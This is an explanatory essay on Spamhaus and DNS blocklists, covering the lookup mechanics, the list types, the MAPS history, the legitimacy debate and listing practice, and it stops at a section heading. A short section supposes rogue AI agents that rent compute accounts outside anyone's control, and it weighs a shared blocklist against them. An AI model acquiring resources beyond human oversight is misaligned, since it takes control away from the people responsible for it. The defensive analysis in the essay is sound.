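# Spamhaus and DNS blocklists: private authority over internet abuse, and what it implies for a shared list of rogue-agent compute accounts

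## What a DNS blocklist is and how a mail server uses it

Spamhaus is a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of internet addresses and domain names it judges to be sending spam, spreading malware or supporting other abuse. These lists are DNS blocklists, which other computers can query through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names, before accepting traffic from an unfamiliar source. Spamhaus has no legal power to stop anyone's email, but so many mail operators refuse mail based on its lists that a company whose address is listed may no longer be able to email much of the world.

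### Addresses, mail servers and names

A computer on the internet sends and receives data using an IP address. In IPv4, the older and still very common version, an address is four numbers between 0 and 255, such as 192.0.2.99. (Addresses beginning 192.0.2 are reserved for examples in documentation.) Addresses come in contiguous ranges, and one hosting company may hold many thousands of neighbouring addresses.

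A mail server is a computer that passes email along. To deliver a message, the sender's server connects to the recipient's server, and the two go through a short series of commands under a protocol called SMTP. The sending server gives its own name, then the address the message supposedly comes from, then the recipient's address, and finally the message itself. A spammer can lie in nearly all of these fields. Lying about the sending server's IP address is much harder, because replies must reach the machine that opened the connection. The IP address is therefore the one fairly reliable fact a receiver has about an unknown sender, and the receiver has it before any of the message arrives.

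The domain name system, or DNS, turns names into addresses. A computer sends a query containing a name, and a DNS server returns a record with the matching IP address or an error meaning that no such name exists. Servers along the way keep a copy of the answer for a while, which makes repeat queries very fast. Blocklists use DNS for a purpose its designers did not intend. The list operator creates an artificial name for each listed address, and a receiving mail server checks whether that name exists.

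### One lookup, step by step

Levine (2010), in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*, set out the format for the Internet Research Task Force, which publishes research on internet protocols, some thirteen years after two engineers had started the first such list. Suppose that a server at 192.0.2.99 connects to a company's mail server, and that the company uses Zen, the combined version of Spamhaus' lists of IP addresses. The company's server then does the following:

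1. It reverses the order of the four numbers, so that 192.0.2.99 becomes 99.2.0.192.
2. It appends the list's domain, which gives `99.2.0.192.zen.spamhaus.org`.
3. It sends an ordinary DNS query for the address belonging to that name.
4. It reads the answer. "No such name" (the technical term is NXDOMAIN) means that 192.0.2.99 is on none of the combined lists. An answer such as 127.0.0.2 means that it is on at least one of them, and the last number identifies which.

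The address is reversed because an IP address goes from general to specific, with the network first and the individual machine last, while a domain name goes from specific to general. Putting the address in domain-name order lets a list operator cover all 256 addresses that begin with 192.0.2 with a single wildcard entry.

The answer has the form of an IP address only because DNS expects one there. Levine recommends addresses beginning with 127, which a computer uses to refer to itself, so that faulty software that tries to connect to the "address" sends no traffic onto the network. Each list operator decides what its codes mean. Spamhaus uses 127.0.0.2 for the SBL, its list of malicious addresses, and 127.0.0.4 for the XBL, its list of compromised machines, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. One query can return several codes.

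A receiver can also request a second record, a line of text that gives the reason for the entry and usually a link to more information. Lists of domains work the same way but without the reversal. To check invalid.edu against a list at doms.example.net, the receiver looks up `invalid.edu.doms.example.net`.

Spamhaus says it answers queries within a few milliseconds, from a network of more than 80 servers around the world. Operators with heavy traffic can avoid the remote query by keeping a copy of the lists on their own DNS server and updating it every few minutes.

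### What the receiver does with a match

A match has no effect of its own. The receiver can reject the mail, count the match towards a spam score, or ignore it.

Rejection usually happens during the opening commands, before the message has been transmitted. In a common set-up that Levine describes, the mail server checks its chosen blocklists in turn and refuses the connection at the first match. (Some operators also check lists of trusted senders and accept mail that matches.) Early rejection saves computing, since a DNS query takes far less than scanning a message for viruses or analysing its text. It is also fairly transparent, because the sending server receives the refusal at once and can report it to its own user. If the receiver instead accepts spam and returns it later, the returned mail goes to an uninvolved third party, because spammers forge the sender's address.

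With scoring, a match is one piece of evidence among several. Filters such as SpamAssassin and Rspamd give each sign of spam a weight and add up the weights, and a message with a high enough total goes to the junk folder or is refused. Spamhaus' *SMTP session phases*, a guide for mail administrators, recommends rejecting a message if the connecting address is on any of the lists in Zen. If a bad address appears only further back in the message's route, or in a link in its text, the guide recommends counting that against the message and using the other evidence to decide what to do with it.

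A mail server's operator can ignore a match by leaving a list out of the configuration, exempting a particular sender, or disregarding some of the codes the list returns. The flow chart in Spamhaus' introductory guide, *Get to know DNS Blocklists*, shows a "company email policy decision" between the lookup and the outcome, and accepting the message is one of the possible outcomes.

The receiving mail server does the blocking. Spamhaus calls itself a "reputation data producer" and insists that each provider decides how to treat the addresses. A rejection notice can still give the impression that Spamhaus blocked the mail. *Microsoft using Spamhaus Lists* (Laura, 2018), a post on the email-delivery blog Word to the Wise, reproduces a notice in which Microsoft's mail service told a sender that it had been "blocked using Spamhaus" and directed the sender to Spamhaus for removal. But Microsoft's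 server had refused the mail under Microsoft's own settings.

An administrator chooses a blocklist once, by entering its name in the mail server's configuration, and the software then applies it to every connection without anyone reviewing individual cases. Levine observes that mail servers using a combined list most often treat any answer as a match, whatever the code. List operators who wanted to shut down have occasionally added a wildcard covering every address on the internet, which would make any server still using that list to reject mail refuse everything it receives.

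Spamhaus has a milder version of the same problem. It returns codes beginning 127.255.255 to signal errors, for example when a query comes through a public DNS service such as Google's or Cloudflare's, and it warns that these codes do not mean a listing. Some mail servers reject all mail anyway, though Levine's specification does require software to treat any returned address as a listing. Levine advises administrators to remember that anyone using a list is "entrusting part of his or her server management" to the people who run it, and to check regularly that the list still works. To allow this check, every list of IPv4 addresses must contain the test entry 127.0.0.2 and must never contain 127.0.0.1.

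### The Spamhaus lists

Spamhaus sorts addresses and domains into separate lists because a hacked laptop calls for a different response than a network that criminals control. The codes in the table come from Spamhaus' *Available Zones*, a reference page for administrators.

| List | What it contains | Code | When a receiver uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBL (Spamhaus Blocklist) | Addresses and ranges that send spam, host malicious content or belong to hosts that shelter abusers | 127.0.0.2 | At connection and during the opening commands; later, on addresses in the headers and links |
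| CSS (Combined Spam Sources) | Senders of low-reputation mail, found automatically | 127.0.0.3 | At connection; later, on addresses in the headers and links |
| XBL (Exploits Blocklist) | Infected, hacked or insecure machines | 127.0.0.4 | At connection; later, on addresses in the headers and links |
| PBL (Policy Blocklist) | Addresses that should not deliver mail directly, such as home connections | 127.0.0.10 or 127.0.0.11 | At connection only |
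| DBL (Domain Blocklist) | Domains with a poor reputation | 127.0.1.x | On names given in the opening commands; later, on names in the headers and links |
| DROP (Don't Route Or Peer) | The worst ranges on the SBL, from which to refuse all traffic | 127.0.0.9, alongside 127.0.0.2 | In firewalls and routers, before any mail handling |

The lists differ widely in size and in how much human work they involve. Spamhaus says the SBL has between 30,000 and 40,000 listings, some covering whole ranges, and a team of investigators maintains it. The CSS is technically part of the SBL, but software produces it. It has 2 to 4 million listings, with 300,000 to 400,000 added every day, according to Spamhaus' *Combined Spam Sources (CSS)* page. The XBL averages 2 million listings, according to Spamhaus' *Exploits Blocklist (XBL)* page, and takes in about 650,000 new detections a day, too many for people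 to review by hand.

The PBL is by far the largest list and the easiest to misread. Spamhaus' *Policy Blocklist (PBL)* page says it covers more than 1.4 billion IPv4 addresses, almost 40% of the usable total, and stresses that they are "not necessarily 'bad'". Most are home or office connections whose owners are supposed to send mail through their provider's server. Many of the entries come from the networks themselves. A laptop that suddenly starts delivering mail straight to strangers' servers is quite probably infected, so it makes sense to refuse it when it connects. It doesn't make sense to check the PBL at any later stage, because ordinary messages also start out from PBL addresses before passing through a provider's server. Spamhaus also warns website owners against using the PBL to block visitors, because it would shut out many legitimate users.

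The DBL can catch spam that the address lists miss. A spammer can evade those lists by moving to a clean IP address, but the message still has to direct the victim to a site, so Spamhaus recommends the DBL particularly for mail that has passed the address checks. Its codes distinguish domains with a bad reputation from legitimate ones that have been hacked. Hacked domains have codes above 127.0.1.100, which Spamhaus advises receivers to use only for scoring links in the body of a message, to avoid punishing the domains' owners.

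DROP goes beyond email. Spamhaus describes it as an advisory "drop all traffic" list and a tiny subset of the SBL. A network that follows it exchanges no traffic with the listed address ranges. Another version identifies whole networks by their registration numbers, for use in routing decisions. Spamhaus has also kept files on people and companies in ROKSO, a register for investigators that mail servers do not query.

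### Spamhaus today

Steve Linford founded Spamhaus in London in 1998. The organisation is now based in Andorra la Vella, Andorra, and its legal name is The Spamhaus Project SLU (Spamhaus, *Privacy Notice*, last updated January 2026). A separate company, Spamhaus Technology Limited, distributes the data to large users and sells subscriptions. Its chief executive, Carel Bitter, told the German internet industry association eco that the raw data comes from large sensor networks, exchanges with other networks and user reports, and that human expertise remains critical no matter how much of the processing is automated (*Real-Time Threat Intelligence in an AI-Driven Threat Landscape*, 2026). The company works in an alliance with abuse.ch, a project that tracks malware. Spamhaus claims on its *About Us* page to protect 4.5 billion users, a figure that is hard to check from outside.

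The Spamhaus fair use policy lets small and medium-sized organisations query the public servers free of charge for non-commercial purposes. Internet providers, commercial spam-filtering services and anyone with heavy traffic need a subscription. Spamhaus may cut off access at its discretion and accepts almost no liability for losses from using the free lists.

Spamhaus is also phasing out the original public servers in favour of a free service from Spamhaus Technology that requires registration. New listings appear on the newer service in real time, compared with a delay of 1 to 15 minutes on the old servers, according to Spamhaus' *DNSBL Access Comparison Table*. Registration also lets the distributor identify a receiver by its access key and disable that key.

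According to *Spamhaus.org commercial and free services*, an undated Spamhaus notice that survives as a forum copy, the free service ran on donated equipment and bandwidth, with financial backing from the commercial service. Spamhaus is still split between a non-profit project and a trading company, which fits that account, but the notice is too old to show how the free service is funded now. Most of the paying customers are on the receiving side of email, and they have little use for a list that blocks mail their own users want.

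Spamhaus is the best known of several list operators. SURBL specialises in domains that appear inside messages. Its *Our Reputation Lists* page describes a combined list in which a single number encodes all the categories a domain falls under. The German company Abusix publishes lists of both addresses and domains. The security company Proofpoint closed SORBS, another long-running set of lists, in June 2024.

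### Rogue AI agents and compute accounts

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts and acquires resources outside the control of any person responsible for it. It needs computers to run on, and it can rent them from a compute provider, a company that rents out servers or GPUs (the processors on which large AI models run). A compute account is a customer account with such a company. A provider that discovers a rogue agent among its customers is in much the same position as a mail operator that has caught a spammer. It can close the account, but the agent may hold accounts with other providers or open a new one the same day, and those providers have no warning. Mail operators responded to spam by sharing lists that nobody was obliged to follow. Cloud and GPU providers could in principle do the same with the compute accounts of rogue agents.

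## Why mail and network operators follow the lists

### From MAPS to Spamhaus

The first DNS blocklist began in the mid-1990s as a private record that two engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, kept of the addresses spam came from. Other network managers wanted to use the list, so the pair published it through the DNS as the Realtime Blackhole List (RBL). They ran it through a non-profit company in California, the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS). The early followers trusted Vixie as a colleague, since network engineers knew him well for his work on BIND, the standard software for DNS servers.

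According to *What Larry Doesn't Get*, by the law professor David Post (2000), MAPS listed spammers on the RBL, along with networks it thought were helping them, for example by hosting the websites that spam advertised. It also listed networks that ran open relays, which are mail servers that forward messages for anyone and so let spammers hide where the messages came from. An internet service provider (ISP) that followed the RBL could discard all mail to or from a listed address. MAPS did not charge for the list at that point.

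The RBL spread quickly and was soon more than a hobby. In *Electronic Commerce*, a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Perritt (2001) wrote that some 20,000 ISPs, companies, government agencies and individuals subscribed to MAPS, and that they made up about 40% of the internet. These figures seem to come from a complaint by a polling company that was suing MAPS for damages and so had good reason to make it look powerful. Still, the complaint named Microsoft and BellSouth among the subscribers.

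MAPS had a rival called ORBS, which Alan Brown ran from New Zealand. ORBS tested mail servers all over the world for open relays without asking permission. If a server's owner blocked the tests, Brown listed the server anyway. Many administrators decided they could not rely on a list of open relays that included servers listed for other reasons. ORBS closed in 2001, after two companies on the list took Brown to court.

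MAPS soon gave up this strong position. LinuxSecurity's *MAPS Subscription Policy Changes* (2001) reproduces a notice of 12 July 2001 in which MAPS told its users to sign a contract by the end of the month or lose access. MAPS had expected large providers to pay for subscriptions while small ones used the free servers. But it had kept upgrading the free servers until large providers had no reason to pay, and the notice described MAPS as its own worst "competition".

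Margie Arbon, MAPS's business development manager, defended the decision to charge in a post to the mailing list of NANOG, the North American Network Operators' Group. Arbon (2001) wrote that MAPS had cost several million dollars, 99% of it paid by Rand and Vixie personally, while some ISPs were making tens of millions of free queries a day. Most mid-sized networks would now pay 5 cents per user per year. The Register's *MAPS to start charging for anti-spam list* (2001) argued instead that, with ORBS gone, MAPS presumably thought it could act as a monopolist, and had "every chance of succeeding".

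It did not succeed. Users immediately began sharing the names of replacements. In a post to a mailing list for the Debian operating system, Bacalle (2001) named seven free lists that together caught nearly every open relay and could replace the MAPS relay list. He had found no replacement for the RBL itself, although it accounted for very few of his matches. Spamhaus launched the SBL the same year, according to its own timeline. It is unclear whether MAPS' decision prompted the launch, but it came when users were looking for replacements. Spamhaus investigators compiled the SBL by hand, which made it a fairly close substitute for the RBL.

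The size of the fee does little to explain the move. *Re: MAPS disabling free access*, a message to a European operators' mailing list, quotes a calculation that a university with 10,000 users would pay $175 a year. The university's administrator did not mind paying but objected to MAPS closing off a list to which users had contributed their own findings. MAPS also wanted a signed contract on less than three weeks' notice in the middle of the summer holidays.

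Quality mattered more as time went on. John Levine, who wrote the specification for the blocklist format, paid $140 a year for MAPS for a while. He told the NANOG list in 2010 that he had dropped it because it offered nothing he couldn't get elsewhere. A message by Larry Sheldon (2010) quotes another operator, Jon Lewis, who had compared the quality and coverage of MAPS with those of other lists, stopped using it and "didn't miss it". Spamhaus had an early reputation for accuracy. In 2003 the mail administrator of a small British ISP put the SBL first among the few lists worth recommending, because it caused almost no collateral damage and listed almost exclusively large spam gangs.

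Spamhaus had the same problem as MAPS, because heavy users prefer a free service to a paid one. It kept the free service for small users and enforced that limit. Bird's *Spamhaus crackdown on abusers*, a post by a company that sends bulk email for its clients, explains that the ban on free queries through public DNS services is part of this policy. Spamhaus probably bans them because such services mix many receivers' queries together, so it cannot tell which receivers are heavy users. MAPS had no comparable way to make large providers pay short of shutting everyone out.

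### What a receiver gets from a list

Receivers follow blocklists mainly because spam costs them money. An ISP has to buy bandwidth and storage for every message that arrives, and employ staff to deal with the results. Grossman's *The spam wars* reports that AOL was at one point filtering up to 780 million junk messages a day, or 22 per account. Operators resented the expense. Zinderdine (2001), in the same NANOG discussion as Arbon, insisted that people may do what they like with their own networks, but that nobody could make him buy equipment to carry spam just because another network failed to enforce its own rules.

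This gives blocklists a large advantage over many other security measures. *Patching security governance* (van Eeten, 2017) discusses one such measure, checking that a network's outgoing traffic carries its true source address. Networks ought to do this because attackers use forged addresses to flood their victims, but a network that installs the check bears the whole burden while others get the benefit. Even so, more than half of the networks tested had installed it, which van Eeten finds surprising. A network that uses a blocklist benefits on the same day, even if no other network uses it, so self-interest is reason enough to adopt one.

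A list also takes little effort to try. Each lookup uses few resources, and *SPAM* (2011), a survey of technical and legal measures against junk mail, notes that blocklists are generally easy to set up. Mail software had built-in support early on. In 2001 the LinuxSecurity page quoted an administrator, Craig Sanders, who was trying out a successor to ORBS by adding it to the end of a setting called `maps_rbl_domains`. The setting was named after MAPS, but an administrator could enter any list there and replace MAPS in a few seconds. Commercial products later made the choice even easier. Laura Atkins, a consultant who advises senders of bulk mail, wrote in CircleID's *Is Spamhaus Still Relevant?* (2012) that some filters and mail appliances came with Spamhaus' lists built in, and that many others let the customer switch them on.

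The alternative is for each network to keep its own list, which takes time that few administrators have. Sobol (2001) quotes a critic of blocklists who conceded that most operators were too lazy to do the work and wanted somebody like MAPS or ORBS to do it for them. Private lists are bad for senders too. Katz (2001) compares them to roach motels, because an address that goes in never comes out. *Affects of the balkanization of mail blacklisting* (jlewis, 2001), by the administrator who started the NANOG discussion, argues that a few central lists with clear policies are much better than thousands of private ones, because nobody who was listed would know how to get off them all or have the time to do it. This is a strong point in favour of Spamhaus that critics of its power tend to overlook, since a company that gets onto a central list by mistake has only one organisation to persuade.

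Complaints constrain list operators. If a list blocks mail that people want, they complain to their provider, which can stop using the list as easily as it started. Atkins thought that without receivers' support Spamhaus would be "just another one in thousands of rarely used blocklists". ORBS lost administrators' trust this way before it ended up in court. But this check works only when someone notices that mail hasn't arrived. A customer expecting an invoice from a regular supplier will ask where it is, but nobody will ask about a first message from a small firm they have never heard of, so wrongly listing that firm does the receiving provider almost no harm.

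Finally, each operator that follows the list makes it more powerful. A listed company can ignore one small ISP that refuses its mail, but if most of its customers' providers refuse it, the company has to stop the spam or persuade Spamhaus that there was none. Atkins reported that major network providers also acted on SBL listings and disconnected customers who appeared in ROKSO, so a listed company could lose its connection as well as its ability to deliver mail. Wider use probably makes the list more attractive to other receivers, because the entries get more attention from the people who can fix the problem, and a sender who is having trouble everywhere is less likely to blame any particular receiver.

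### How many receivers follow Spamhaus

No independent count of the lists' reach exists. In November 2026 Spamhaus' home page applied its figure of 4.5 billion to mailboxes instead of users. Many people have more than one mailbox, so the figure is only a rough indication that the lists reach a large part of the world's email. Spamhaus Technology says that the world's largest mailbox providers trust its data, but this is a sales claim and doesn't specify which lists they use or for what.

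Outside evidence supports the picture of wide use but doesn't give a total. Atkins, who dealt with both sides, thought in 2012 that Spamhaus probably had the largest footprint of any list operator. She knew of at least one major American webmail provider that used some of its lists, and a number of mid-sized ISPs and companies that used the SBL. She said the PBL was the most popular list, which makes sense because a receiver can use it without accepting anyone's judgement about who is a spammer. Microsoft's rejection notices show that it was using Spamhaus data in 2018.

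*Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) measured how often blocklists stop actual spam sent through residential proxies, which pass a customer's traffic through other people's home connections. The researchers ran some of these proxies themselves and watched spammers use them. When a spammer managed to transmit a message, the receiving server rejected it 76% of the time. About 30% of all delivery failures happened because the proxy's address was on a blocklist that the server used, and nearly all the rest happened because of the message's content. These figures cover all blocklists together, and spammers who use proxies are trying hard to avoid them. Even so, blocklists evidently stopped a good deal of spam on a wide range of servers, though content filters stopped more.

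### Reputation among operators

Costs and convenience explain why a receiver would want a list, but they don't fully explain why so many receivers settled on the same one. Sowell (2018), in *The Role of Norms in Internet Security*, attributes this to reputation within a small professional community. The people who run large mail systems mostly know each other. They meet in bodies such as the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group, exchange information about where abuse is coming from, and all want less of it. Sowell borrows an example from the legal scholar Robert Ellickson and compares them to the cattle ranchers of Shasta County, California, who settled disputes over stray animals through informal rules and gossip and rarely went to court.

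Mail and network operators can't personally know everyone who runs a network on the internet, so in Sowell's account they rely on blocklists. He calls list operators "reputation aggregators". Mailbox providers around the world send them live data on the networks that are sending abuse, and the list operators add evidence from their own decoys. When many independent sources report the same network, the list operator in effect publishes a recommendation to block it, and withdraws the recommendation when the abuse stops. This lets a provider act on the experience of providers on other continents that it has never dealt with.

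Sowell also thinks a listing works as a signal. A new marketing firm may not know the rules, and it can learn from a short listing that they exist. Networks that usually clean up quickly may get a private warning instead. If a hosting company does the minimum and then takes on another abusive customer, the list operators widen its listing over time. Sowell admits that reputation does little against committed criminals, who have no good name to lose. The list operators pass their evidence on these criminals to the police, but prosecutions do not always follow.

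The comparison with ranchers is too favourable to the blocklists, though. A rancher whose cattle stray this year may have a neighbour's cattle on his land the next, so everyone has a reason to keep the rules fair. Mail operators are in a similar position with each other, but most of the people they block are outside their community. A newsletter publisher or a small shop does not attend the working group or take part in the gossip, and may learn about the rules only when its mail starts bouncing.

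Nearly every part of the internet is private property, and the owner decides how to secure it. Van Eeten's study starts from this fact, which explains a lot about blocklists, although he did not examine them. He argues that international conferences on internet governance mostly produce talk because the people who run the machines are not there. A blocklist operator has no more formal authority than a conference does, but owners have set up their own equipment to act on the operator's decisions.

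He and his colleagues then measured what voluntary efforts had achieved, with widely varying results. In one Dutch project, they calculated the share of each ISP's customers who had infected computers and presented the comparison at a closed meeting of the ISPs. Staff at the worst-performing ISPs asked for the report so they could get more money from their managers, and within months those ISPs' infection rates were below the market average. The Dutch police, prosecutors and consumer regulator also wrote to the country's ten worst hosting companies and arranged to visit them, but the researchers found no overall effect. One company refused to meet, and the worst of the ten remained the worst.

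The number of companies is probably part of the reason. In most countries fewer than ten ISPs cover over 90% of the market, while the world has around 45,000 hosting companies, most of which never send anyone to a meeting. Hosting companies also told the researchers that customers hardly cared how well they dealt with abuse. In another experiment the team reported abuse to providers directly, and about half of the cases were cleaned up. The sender's reputation made no difference. That result fits rather badly with Sowell's emphasis on trusted relationships, though the reports contained full technical details, which may have made trust less necessary.

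Spamhaus needs mailbox providers to use its blocklists, and a small number of them handle a very large share of the world's email. Persuading those few is much easier than persuading 45,000 hosting companies to behave well. A listing can still put pressure on a host that doesn't care about its reputation, because its customers need their mail delivered.

### The dispute over legitimacy

People disputed almost from the beginning whether anybody should have this kind of power. Lawrence Lessig, one of the best-known scholars of internet law, attacked MAPS in a magazine column on 31 December 1998. Stanford CIS's *The Spam Wars* (2001) summarises the column as describing a looming "spam war" between "spam vigilantes" and the ISPs that resisted them. Lessig disliked spam, but he objected that activists nobody had chosen were settling basic questions about how the internet would work by drawing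 up rules for mail servers and organising a boycott of anyone who broke them. He admitted that he did not know what could replace them. In a later column, *Code Breaking*, he added that the administrators who subscribed were "desperate" and that some lists allowed no appeal.

Halmu (2001), who was campaigning against MAPS, told the NANOG list that no private party had the right to appoint itself a censor, and that such a role required law and a government mandate. Another participant replied that MAPS did not censor anything because it only provided a list of addresses.

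Post's essay is the most careful defence of the lists. He accepts much of Lessig's general theory, including the claims that software design regulates people much as law does and that choosing a design means choosing between values. Lessig concludes that such choices belong to politics. Post disagrees, and gives the English language as a counterexample. Its grammar and vocabulary also shape social life and carry values, yet nobody wants a ministry to decide how it should develop. It changes through millions of separate decisions. Post thinks that rules for the internet can develop in the same way, and that the RBL is a reasonable example because each ISP decides for itself whether to follow it. In his view, the "vigilantes" could just as well be called activists. He is also suspicious of collective decisions, because they bind people who disagree with them and Lessig had not explained what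 would keep that power in check.

The argument depends on people having alternatives. Lessig expected commerce to produce a few large companies and a uniform set of rules, but Post replied that he saw no sign of this. He pointed out that a bookshop lets people browse because they would otherwise go to another bookshop. When he was writing, MAPS competed with ORBS, and other groups were fighting spam in other ways.

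Events since then support Post's argument about receivers better than the size of Spamhaus might suggest. MAPS was the dominant list in July 2001, and it lost that position after it made its terms less attractive. Its followers could leave by changing a line in a configuration file, and many did. Spamhaus' followers can do the same today. They would get more spam until they found a substitute, but no contract or law keeps them in. So one list can have most of the market and still have to please its users.

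It works much less well for the people on the list. The customer in Post's bookshop is the person who wants to browse, and can walk out. A listed sender is not the receiver's customer and has no say in which lists the receiver uses. The sender can't go to another provider either, because the person it wants to reach has a mailbox at this one. A mistake does more harm when one list dominates. If ten lists each had a tenth of the market, a mistake by one would cut a company off from about a tenth of its correspondents, whereas a mistake by a list that nearly everyone follows cuts it off from nearly all of them. Receivers may decide independently to adopt the list, but a listing still has a coordinated effect, and Post himself describes MAPS as coordinating "a kind of group boycott".

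Perritt raised a version of this objection within a year. He observed that most private rule-making rests on consent. Members of a club or customers of an online service have agreed to its rules, at least on paper. MAPS was applying its rules to people with whom it had no contract, through equipment that belonged to others. He also saw a conflict between ISPs that wanted to avoid the cost of bulk mail and senders who wanted to reach the whole internet, and asked why one side should win merely because it could put its preference into software. He warned that ISPs might not stay free to choose whether to subscribe, because a list operator could start listing every ISP that refused. Religious groups or copyright owners could use the same method for their own purposes.

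Post's side has a decent reply to part of this. Senders never had a right to put messages on other people's computers, and they had no say in how receivers filtered mail even before blocklists existed. If Spamhaus disappeared, receivers would go back to thousands of private lists, and a wrongly listed sender would be worse off. But this only shows that a central list is better than many bad ones. The argument gives the list operator no particular reason to be fair to a sender whom nobody at the receiving end will miss.

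Lessig's own remedy was legislation. *Lessig on Spam* (Ito, 2003) reproduces a post in which he praised an analysis of the problems with blocklists but regretted that it had left this option out. He wanted Congress to offer bounties to people who tracked down spammers, and *A modest proposal to end spam* (McCullagh, 2003) reported that he was confident enough to bet his job on it. Ito liked the general idea but doubted that punishment would work across borders. Congress instead passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which an essay in the libertarian magazine Cato Unbound later used against Lessig, complaining that politicians had legalised bulk junk mail. One poor statute doesn't prove that legislation could never have worked, but it does make it hard to argue that receivers should have waited for it.

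On balance, Post was right that receivers may follow whatever list they like, and Lessig was right that the result is a form of government over people who never agreed to it. Competition protects those people only when their interests match the receivers'. Otherwise they depend on the rules the list operator sets for itself.

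## How Spamhaus decides what to list

Spamhaus writes and publishes its own policy for each list, and its staff and software apply that policy. In its advice to internet providers, Spamhaus says that it is not a law enforcement agency and doesn't claim to know every country's laws. It says that it bases the lists on its own published policies, and that all its users agree with them. That last claim is overstated, since most administrators have probably never read the policies.

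### The standard

Spamhaus defines spam as unsolicited bulk email, and a message must meet both conditions to count. According to Spamhaus' *FAQs*, a message is unsolicited if the recipient has not given "verifiable permission" for it, and bulk if it is part of a larger collection of messages. A personal email to a stranger is therefore not spam, nor is a newsletter sent to 100,000 willing subscribers.

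Under this definition, a message can be spam whatever it says and even if it is legal. American law lets a company send advertising to strangers if it gives them a way to opt out, so a sender can obey the law and still end up on the SBL. In a 2025 article, Spamhaus classed cold emailing, in which salespeople write to strangers to find customers, as spam.

Spamhaus doesn't consider whether an email is legal, because laws differ between countries and police and courts are often far too slow to stop abuse. Its definition of spam also makes investigations easier. Investigators would need a lawyer for every case if they had to decide whether an advertisement was misleading or broke Italian consumer law. Whether the recipient signed up is a question of fact, and the sender must be able to prove that they did. Spamhaus therefore tells senders to use confirmed opt-in, which means adding people to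 a mailing list only after they click a link in a confirmation email.

Besides senders of spam, the SBL lists the addresses of websites that spam advertises, sellers of spamming software, phishing sites, computers that try to guess other people's passwords, and servers that control networks of infected machines. A company can therefore be listed without having sent any email. An address qualifies if it "appears" to Spamhaus to be under the control of abusers or available for their use. This standard requires much less than proof, and Spamhaus itself judges whether the evidence meets it.

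### Where the evidence comes from

The most important source is the spamtrap, an email address that nobody uses to subscribe to anything. Bulk mail that arrives there is good evidence that the sender got the address without permission, and the definition of spam depends on permission. According to Spamhaus' *Sender Guidelines*, trap hits come most often from purchased, rented and harvested address lists. A single hit is weak evidence, because a real subscriber may have mistyped an address. Word to the Wise describes the SBL as relying on the volume of mail to addresses known not to have opted in.

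Other evidence comes from watching how machines behave. An infected laptop that tries to deliver mail often gives a nonsensical name, or a different name each time it connects, and a sensor can record this whatever the message says. In *Policy in Action*, a talk to the network operators' group NANOG, Spamhaus' industry liaison Stith (2024) asked operators to share their connection records, malware samples and passive DNS data. Passive DNS is a historical record of which names have pointed to which addresses, so an investigator can use it to see where a scam site was before it moved.

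Spamhaus used to take no spam reports from the public because it had its own traps, according to the network operator Suresh Ramasubramanian, quoted in Keymer (2012). It now runs a portal for reports but requires an account even to submit a single one, which Spamhaus says limits abuse and keeps the data reliable. This seems wise, since an anonymous form would make it easy to get a competitor into trouble. Some companies contribute in bulk, such as the anti-phishing firm PhishFort, which shares its verified detections.

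Investigators also try to find out who is behind an address or domain. They used to rely heavily on Whois, the public record of domain and address registrations. After the EU's data protection law, GDPR, took effect, registrars began to withhold much of this information. Spamhaus complains that in some cases they also withhold the details of companies and of people outside the EU, though the law doesn't protect either group in the same way.

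### How investigators make an SBL entry

A case in Stith's talk shows how an SBL entry comes about. A business called RDP.monster advertised remote-desktop servers that customers could rent anonymously. Its network was registered to a man in the Belgian town of Dinant, who turned out to be a front. Spamhaus listed more and more of the network's addresses on the SBL and pressured the companies that connected it to the internet. Then somebody made a mistake that revealed the real operator, a French company called Stellar Group.

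Stellar Group moved to a new network number of its own and used a block of 256 addresses leased from a Bulgarian broker. Spamhaus put the block on the SBL and on DROP, its list of address ranges to refuse all traffic from. Spamhaus did not need to wait for abuse from the new addresses because, in Stith's words, knowing who owned the network was "sufficient to preventively list" it.

This is sensible if the identification is right. A bulletproof host that has just moved to a new network will almost certainly carry on as before, and it would be perverse to wait for new victims. But Stith's slides don't explain what the mistake was, so an outsider can't check the link between the old network and the new one. If Spamhaus got such a link wrong, it would be blocking a company that had not yet done anything.

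An investigator's entry takes effect quickly because Spamhaus rebuilds the SBL every five minutes. Spamhaus emails the network or hosting company responsible for the address only when it makes the listing, so some hosts will first learn of the problem when their customers' mail starts to bounce. Sometimes Spamhaus first publishes an "informational" listing, which serves as a warning and blocks nothing. An SBL listing can also cover a whole range of addresses, including those of customers who have done nothing wrong.

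### How software fills the CSS and XBL

The CSS originally targeted snowshoe spam, in which a sender spreads a campaign over so many addresses and domains that none of them sends enough to attract attention. Only software that compares many senders at once is likely to detect the pattern. MailChannels' *fifty questions for spamhaus with our answers* quotes Spamhaus as saying the name refers to how a snowshoe spreads the walker's weight over a wide area.

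Spamhaus says a CSS listing always results from multiple events and heuristics (rules of thumb its software applies). These include signs that mail is unsolicited or that the sender doesn't remove dead addresses from its mailing list, as well as faulty server settings. Spamhaus does not publish the full set or say how much each one counts.

In August 2025 the CSS listed the mailing-list servers of NANOG, one of the main meeting places for the world's network operators, as a source of spam. Levine (2025), in *FYI*, explained to the mailing list's members that the software uses some quite obscure clues, such as a link to a domain that shares its name servers with a phishing site. He was surprised by the mistake and said he hadn't seen one like it for some time. The operators could work out what had happened because one of their members is a leading expert on blocklists, but a dentist's office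 with the same problem could not.

Spamhaus can also greatly change the size of the list by its own decision. In *Additional protection with an expanding Email Spam IPs Dataset* (2022), Spamhaus Technology announced that the CSS would gain about 1.5 million listings over the next four to six months, roughly doubling its size. The amount of spam presumably wasn't going to double in that time, so the extra listings must have come from new data or broader criteria.

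The XBL is less contentious because few people object to blocking email from infected computers. *Spamhaus Blacklist*, a guide by the email company Netcore Cloud, says that most of the XBL's data comes from an older project, the Composite Blocking List (CBL). *CBL (Composite Blocking List)*, a guide to removal from that list, says that the CBL relies only on observable technical evidence that a machine is compromised, and ignores complaints and the content of messages. One common kind of evidence is a connection to a sinkhole, a server that researchers have put in place of one that criminals used to control infected machines. An uninfected computer has little reason to contact it.

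But healthy machines can look infected too. Spamhaus warns that this can happen when an organisation puts its mail servers behind a load balancer, a device that shares traffic among several machines. It says the solution may be to redesign the system, which the organisation would have to do even though it had no infection and sent no spam.

### How the PBL and DBL differ

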